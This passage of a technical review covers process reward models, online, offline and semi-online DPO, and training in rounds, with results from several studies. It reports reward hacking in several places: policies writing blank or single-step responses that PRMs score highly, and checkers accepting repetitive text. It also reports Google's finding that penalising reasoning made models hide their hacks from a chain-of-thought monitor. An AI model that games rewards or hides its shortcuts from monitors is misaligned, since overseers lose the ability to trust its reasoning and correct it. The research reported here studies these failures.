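| Correct | 3.60 | 0.89 |
| Faulty | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| Faulty, with two remarks | 3.85 | 0.13 |

With a sum, two remarks are enough to lift the wrong solution above the right one. With PURE they make no difference.

Cheng and colleagues show the effect in a real training example, a wrong solution that began with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of working. Summing rewards gave the thinking steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six working steps negative returns, including the correct ones. Training on such returns teaches the policy to think about the problem and never solve it. PURE gave all nine steps negative returns, with the lowest, −0.32, at the first incorrect step.

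They tested both rules on three Qwen2.5 models, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. Training with sums collapsed almost at once. With PURE, training on the PRM's scores alone matched training on verified answers in about 30% as many updates. The best model, which also had verified answers for 10% of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks. Summing may also have contributed to the collapse in the Case Western team's pilot, which added up normalised step scores from a frozen PRM.

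The minimum also has a weakness, because an extra step can never raise it. A policy that writes "12 × £3 = £36" and stops would score 0.90, slightly more than the complete correct solution. Cheng and colleagues saw some policies that wrote a single step and others that wrote none.

Training on verified answers can also fail. In some runs, the answer checker accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

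### PRM scores, verified answers and a mixture

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used PURE to compare two PRMs as sources of reward. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and learned from the PRM800K solutions, but one used the human labels while the other, the unsupervised PRM, used neither step labels nor final answers. The unsupervised PRM proposes where the first error in each solution occurs. A language model then receives about 13 solutions at a time, with a plus sign after each step before the proposed error and a minus sign after the error. The PRM learns to propose errors for which the language model assigns these signs a high probability.

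The researchers trained three policies on the harder MATH problems for up to 532 updates. They rewarded each policy with verified answers, PRM scores, or PRM scores plus verified answers for 10% of the data, and ran each combination of policy and reward three times. The table shows average accuracy in percent on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. "Collapsed" means that reward hacking ended at least one run early, and any score shown for that combination comes from the last checkpoint before the collapse.

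| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised PRM | Collapsed, no score | Collapsed, no score | 45.8, collapsed |
| Supervised PRM and answers | 47.2, collapsed | Collapsed, no score | 46.5, collapsed |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6, collapsed | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM and answers | 48.2, collapsed | 54.1 | 47.2 |

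The supervised PRM failed with all three policies, even though PURE was meant to prevent this. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it failed in fewer than 50 updates. Adding verified answers didn't reliably help, and in one run with the smallest model the collapse came earlier with them than without. Cheng and colleagues had better results with their own supervised PRM, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the particular PRM.

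These collapses were much easier to spot than the slow decline in AgentPRM. The reward and the KL divergence jumped while the responses suddenly became shorter. Policies trained with the supervised PRM ended up writing blank or nearly blank responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Examples of such responses scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

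To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third with the usual supervised method, but on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The blank responses disappeared, but Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the reward by putting its whole solution into one long step. The form of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, but it isn't clear what in the human labels led the PRM to reward blank responses.

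### DeepSeek's objections

The AI company DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it requires a pipeline of its own.

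Later methods deal with the first two objections fairly well in some settings. Each action an agent takes is a natural step. PRIME needs neither step boundaries nor step labels. It also retrains its PRM within the same run, although its token rewards may not identify the real mistake.

The objection about hacking is harder to answer. Cheng and colleagues blame the sum rather than the PRM, but replacing the sum did not save the supervised PRM in Gadetsky and colleagues' tests. Their unsupervised PRM is better evidence against "inevitably", since it trained both Qwen2.5-Math models to the end without any sign of hacking. However, those runs lasted only 532 updates, and the same PRM failed with the third policy. Verified answers were the only reward that worked with all three policies, which supports DeepSeek's choice for problems where a program can check the answer. But their accuracy was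 0.9 to 4.1 points lower than the unsupervised PRM's, if one counts the checkpoints from before the collapse.

### When an update makes the PRM worse

In PRIME, updating the PRM on new solutions kept it accurate as the policy changed, but *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* found that updating can also make a PRM less accurate. The study's reward model is an implicit PRM that learns to predict the final result from every prefix, rather than only from the complete solution. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, this model was updated during training with no correction for the mix of right and wrong solutions. Its accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model.

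The study attributes the problem to unbalanced data. Suppose the policy solves the pens problem in seven of eight attempts. The reward model can then achieve a fairly low loss by giving all eight solutions a score of 0.875, which says nothing about which one is wrong. Two corrections address this:

- **Weights.** If a share $\mu$ of the solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of $1-\mu$ and each wrong one a weight of $\mu$. In the example, the seven right solutions get 0.125 each and the wrong one gets 0.875, so both groups have the same total weight.
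- **A shifted starting point.** The loss adds $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ to the model's output before converting it to a probability. In the example this is 1.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.875. The reward model therefore doesn't have to learn that the problem is easy, and can concentrate on what distinguishes the wrong solution.

Either correction made the updates stable, and the two together worked best. In a separate test with Qwen3-0.6B, they raised the policy's average score on five maths benchmarks from 15.4% to 16.7%. The models are small and the gain is modest, but the first test shows that frequent updates alone don't guarantee an accurate reward model. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. This also removes the most unbalanced groups, which may be one reason its updates worked.

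Updates are probably safer when they bring in reliable new labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. They call the quality of the critique a process reward, although it doesn't apply to individual reasoning steps. A second model predicts this reward when no human critique is available. This second model gradually lost accuracy during training when they froze it, but stayed accurate when they updated it in every iteration, using new critiques that a language model had compared with human ones. The whole method, including the comparisons, added 26% to the time per update for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

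The same experiments also show that mixing rewards can make the policy worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded critique quality only on examples with human critiques, and used outcome rewards for the rest, the policy did worse than with outcome rewards throughout. They attribute this to the inconsistency between the two rewards. PURE also mixes rewards, but its PRM scores every solution, with verified answers as a supplement.

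### When training changes what the model writes

A policy can improve its score by fixing its reasoning or by rewording it. Suppose the prompt for the pens problem accidentally includes the answer, and the model writes, "The answer key says £29, so I'll work backwards." A penalty for that sentence could teach the model to ignore the key or to use it without saying so.

Google saw something like the second result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Vincent Cheng (2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model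 left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, hacks that the model didn't mention in its written reasoning became about four times as common. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that relied on that reasoning would have become less useful as hacking increased.

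Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking features, since a policy can learn more shortcuts even when its reasoning isn't penalised. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google avoids penalising its models' reasoning.

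A PRM deliberately puts this kind of pressure on the reasoning, since it scores the written steps. It is meant to reward correct steps rather than penalise admissions, but if it gives a low score to "The answer key says £29" and a high score to invented working, training still rewards the policy for hiding the shortcut. A developer could reduce the risk by scoring only the solution shown to the user, not the private reasoning. Checks on the outcome, like those that caught the fake test functions, don't depend on an honest account of the reasoning.

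### Do offline step labels carry the same risk?

Google's measurements come from an online penalty, so they are only indirect evidence on this question, but there is a plausible mechanism. Suppose a stored pair marks a step of ordinary working as preferred over one that mentions the answer key. Step-DPO lowers the probability of the rejected step, and some of that probability can move to solutions that use the key without mentioning it. The loss is computed only from the text, so it can't distinguish a model that has stopped using the key from one that has only stopped mentioning it.

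Offline training should make the problem less severe, because the dataset is fixed and the program never scores the policy's new text. In an online run, the policy may happen to write a new form of concealment, get a higher score for it and then write it more often. Even offline, the policy could generalise from the stored pairs and become less open about its shortcuts.

An auditor can also search a stored dataset for pairs in which the model admits to a shortcut in the rejected step, and either remove them or replace the preferred step with one that openly solves the problem another way. An accidental penalty like Google's would be visible in the labels before training, if someone looked for it. To measure the risk, a developer could train one copy of a model with such pairs and another without them, give both a set of problems with leaked answers, and count how often each uses a leaked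 answer without mentioning it.

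## Can training in rounds combine the two?

Training in rounds keeps a set of labels fixed for a while and then replaces it. A developer can check each set before it affects the model, as in offline training. Each new set covers the mistakes that the policy makes by then, much as in online training. One round goes as follows:

1. The program saves a copy of the current policy, and the copy writes solutions to a batch of problems.
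2. A scorer, such as a PRM or a Monte Carlo labeller, labels the steps.
3. The program stores the solutions and labels in a file, along with the versions of the policy and the scorer. The developer checks a sample and corrects or removes faulty labels.
4. The policy trains on the file, often with the saved copy as the reference model.
5. The updated policy writes the solutions for the next round.

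Suppose the first file has many pairs that prefer "£36 − £9 = £27" to "£36 − £9 = £25", but no solution that reaches £28.50. If training makes the £28.50 solution more common, the policy will probably write it in the second round, and the scorer can then label it. By then the policy rarely writes the £25 step, so few new pairs include it. Training in rounds does less to correct a faulty scorer. In AgentPRM, the policy exploited each round's PRM until a new one replaced it.

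Storing each batch also protects training from technical failures. *SPOGW* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs GRPO in rounds for this reason. Its policy writes workflows, which are programs that call other language models. Scoring a workflow requires running it, and a single call that hangs can halt an ordinary GRPO run. *SPOGW* instead samples and scores the whole batch first, trains from the stored file, and uses the new checkpoint to write the next batch. It also keeps only the groups whose scores vary most, since these give GRPO more to learn from. It scores whole workflows, not individual steps.

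### How long should a round last?

If the program makes $s$ updates between refreshes, a run of $U$ updates has $U/s$ rounds, and the average solution is $(s-1)/2$ updates old when the policy trains on it. The table applies this to the illustrative online run from the cost comparison, with 500 updates, 64 solutions per update and eight steps per solution. It assumes every batch contains one 4,000-token solution, the policy writes 100 tokens per second, and there are enough GPUs to write all the solutions in a batch at once. The last column assumes an auditor checks 400 step labels per round.

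| Updates per round | Rounds | Average age of a solution | Minimum time spent generating | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 updates | 5.6 hours | 200,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.5 updates | 33 minutes | 20,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.5 updates | 3.3 minutes | 2,000 |
| 500 | 1 | 249.5 updates | 40 seconds | 400 |

Longer rounds reduce waiting and checking, but they don't reduce the number of tokens if the policy trains on each solution once. In all four rows, training needs 32,000 solutions and about 205 million tokens of continuations to label them. To save tokens, the program has to train on each batch several times. With four passes, it needs 8,000 solutions and about 51 million tokens of continuations.

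The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness. A batch can match the current policy more closely after 100 small updates than after 10 large ones, so a suitable interval depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the loss keeps the policy near the reference model.

### Semi-online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues tested different intervals with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. For mathematics, the policy wrote several solutions to each problem from NuminaMath, a large set of competition problems. A program checked the answers and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. It skipped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. For general chat, the policy answered 1,000 real user prompts, and a reward model chose the best and worst response to each.

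In the table, $s$ is again the number of updates between refreshes. The first three score columns give accuracy on mathematics tests. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, and Arena-Hard uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
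| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the data-generating model every 100 updates gave as much benefit as fully online training. On MATH-500, semi-online DPO with $s = 100$ beat offline DPO by 5.2 points, while online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old data did no harm.

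Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the reference model rather than the new solutions. The offline run kept the original reference model, while the semi-online and online DPO runs updated it along with the model that wrote the solutions. When Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference model fixed in online DPO, responses became very short and accuracy fell. The chat experiments are a cleaner test because every run kept the same reference model. Online DPO still scored 29.9 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Some of that difference may come from reward hacking, since the reward model gives long responses higher scores and the policy learned to write them.

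The best interval is less clear from the chat results. On Arena-Hard, $s = 10$ scored 7.4 points below online DPO, but with GPT-4-1106 as the judge the gap was less than two points. An interval of 100 made chat training unstable. With 32 prompts per update, 100 updates would go through all 1,000 prompts about three times before a refresh. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, so it isn't clear whether the task or the settings caused the instability.

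Refreshing the samples does not solve two other problems. In the semi-online and online mathematics runs, the policy's entropy fell sharply, so its solutions became less varied. This makes it harder to find both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Adding an entropy term to the loss did not reliably prevent the fall. Skills that the reward doesn't measure can also decline, even with new samples. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%.

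Lanchantin and colleagues expect longer intervals to save time, because the program can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel, but they do not report the time saved. They also score whole responses. The same intervals may work for correctness labels, but success rates depend on the policy, so they may need refreshing more often.

### Step labels in rounds

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, the 2024 paper with the theorem about fixed data sources, describes an early step-level version. In each round, the current policy searches a tree of partial solutions, and the program pairs a high-value next step with a low-value one. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy runs the next search.

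Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, developed an iterative version of Step-DPO. Their system alternates between a small planner, which describes the next step, and a larger model, which carries it out. Both learn from step pairs. Each round uses about 3,000 problems. The program picks four points in a solution to each problem, has the current policy write two candidate next steps at each point, and estimates the success rate $\hat g$ after each candidate from eight continuations. It keeps the pair only if

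$$\log \hat g(x, y_+) - \log \hat g(x, y_-) > 0.4$$

where $x$ is the prefix and $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the better and worse candidates. The better step's success rate must therefore be at least about 1.5 times the worse step's. The policy makes four passes over the pairs with the Step-DPO loss, using its own copy from the start of the round as the reference model.

The threshold removes small differences between good steps but lets through a lot of noise on hard problems. With plain counts, a pair of steps with seven and six successes out of eight fails the test, while a pair with two and one passes. If both steps had a true success rate of 5%, nearly half of such pairs would still pass, and luck would determine which step came out ahead. The actual estimates are weighted, which may reduce this noise.

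The labels are also less up to date than the candidate steps. On the easier benchmarks, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model generates the continuations to save compute. The weights are partly meant to correct for the difference between this model and the base model, but a step's estimated success rate may still differ from the latest policy's.

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic. All the methods started with supervised fine-tuning and used the same amount of training data, though not necessarily the same compute. Only the last column includes the planner.

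| Starting model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Planner with iterative Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO beat DPO by 5.8 to 7.5 points and came within a point of GRPO on every model. When Xiong and colleagues kept the planner but replaced Step-DPO with DPO, the Llama average fell from 66.1% to 55.3%. Step pairs gave large gains, but the main comparisons don't show whether refreshing the pairs helps, because none includes a model trained for equally long on first-round pairs alone.

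More rounds don't always help. In the earlier three-round comparison, Step-KTO kept improving while IRPO got worse.

The scorer can also improve from round to round. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) updated a policy and a PRM together for three rounds, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the steps of new solutions, and the PRM trained on those labels. The PRM then rated each solution by its lowest step score, and DPO trained the policy on pairs of the best and worst solutions. The policy's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7% after the first round, 64.0% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The PRM also got better at finding wrong steps, with only about 7,500 DeepSeek-V3 queries per round.

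About two-thirds of the policy's gain came in the first round. In separate single-round tests, choosing pairs by final answer gave 63.0% and choosing them by PRM score gave 62.8%, so using step scores to choose pairs made little difference. The starting model mattered much more. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best way of choosing pairs raised the average only from 25.4% to 26.5%.

### Reinforcement-learning accuracy with less compute

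Tu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, DPO-VP, which pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and uses no step labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems. Accuracy had nearly levelled off after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2 to make the solutions more varied.

Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training on four A800 GPUs, and all rounds together took 72 to 84 GPU-hours. The table compares the result with two models trained with reinforcement learning on verified answers, using the same starting model and number of problems. The GPU-hours for those two are estimates from the reported number of GPUs and days.

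| Model | Average, five tests | Average, three larger tests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0 | 35.3 | – |
| DPO-VP | 48.2 | 49.0 | 72–84 (A800) |
| PURE with verified answers only | 47.7 | 52.8 | 192 (A100) |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8 | 49.4 | 1,152 (H100) |

On the five-test average, DPO-VP matches reinforcement learning with less than half the GPU-hours. But two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and DPO-VP leads PURE by two or three problems on each. On the three larger tests, PURE is 3.8 points ahead. DPO-VP still matches SimpleRL-Zero on those three with about a fourteenth of the GPU-hours, although SimpleRL-Zero's scores come from its own technical report rather than a rerun. Tu and colleagues also warn that DPO explores too little to keep improving in large-scale, long-term training.

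### Apertus 1.5

A developer can also train on a fixed dataset first and switch to new samples afterwards. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, compared several combinations for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The offline pairs came from 24 other models. In online DPO, the current policy wrote 8 or 12 responses to each prompt, and a language model scored each whole response to choose the best and worst. These are average scores for an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model:

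| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs in each update | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Both combinations beat either method alone, but they also used more training pairs. On the final versions of the fine-tuned model, online DPO did as well as the mixture, so the team used online DPO alone.

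Because of a bug, the "online" runs in an earlier set sampled from the model as it was before training instead of from the current policy. The best of them still improved the average by 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO. That advantage can't have come from fresh samples from the current policy, but it may have come from training on the model's own responses or from the different judge that scored them.

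The 70-billion-parameter model behaved differently. On Apertus 1.5 70B, offline DPO averaged 56.1, the mixture 55.6 and online DPO 55.5, but the online and mixed runs used the small model's learning rate and $\beta$, which puts them at a disadvantage. In a test on the model's predecessor, the online settings that worked best for the small model shortened responses from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ prevented this. Offline DPO's lead also came mainly from chat, where it scored 39.5 against 24.2, while online DPO was ahead by 5.3 points on knowledge and 4.4 on following instructions.

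The team therefore ran offline DPO first, which made responses longer again, and then online DPO with a lower learning rate. The two stages together raised the larger model's average from 55.3 to 61.2. The online stage used 144 nodes with four GPUs each for just under 12 hours, or up to about 6,900 GPU-hours.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain why online DPO did less well on the larger model. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), online training beat offline training at both 8 and 70 billion parameters when the same judge supplied both signals. At 70 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate was 85.5% online and 81.0% offline. According to the paper, if only human-labelled pairs are available, online training needs a new reward model and may lose this advantage.

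### Can a cautious offline stage make hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more conservative offline stage led to more reward hacking online. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat preferences, using $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A larger $\beta$ is more conservative because it is meant to keep the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each policy online on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and separately measured the policy's real accuracy.

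Their measure of hacking compares the growth of the reward with the growth of accuracy:

$$G(t) = \frac{r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(0)|} - \frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(t)}{|r_{\mathrm{true}}(0)|}, \qquad \mathrm{AUGC} = \int_0^T \max\big(G(t), 0\big)\, dt$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ is the reward models' average score and $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is accuracy. AUGC rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 at the lowest value to 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

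These numbers are hard to interpret because the reward has no natural zero. The reward models learn only from differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change how they rank responses. But it would change the first fraction in the formula, which is 101 if the reward rises from 0.01 to 1.01 and about 1.1 if it rises from 10.01 to 11.01. The three policies can start with different rewards, so their AUGC values may not be comparable. In the lowest-$\beta$ run, $G$ fell as low as −3 million, which suggests a starting reward very close to zero. AUGC ignores negative values, and $G$ was negative for most of training. A negative value means the reward grew less than accuracy did, the opposite of hacking.

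The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage, because $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift in the online stage too. And there was apparently only one run per value of $\beta$. Three unrelated numbers have a one-in-six chance of being in increasing order, so the perfect correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report is not statistically significant, although they give a p-value below 0.05.

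The measurements give little support to their explanation, which is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them into areas where the reward models are unreliable. Entropy after the offline stage was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and responses from the high-$\beta$ policy were closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models' scores for them did differ more from one another. The proof in the paper's appendix also shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, which contradicts the claim it is meant to prove.

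The experiment tested only one policy model, with rewards for whole responses, so it provides little evidence about step labels or other models. A more informative test would give all three policies the same online penalty, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare their accuracy directly.
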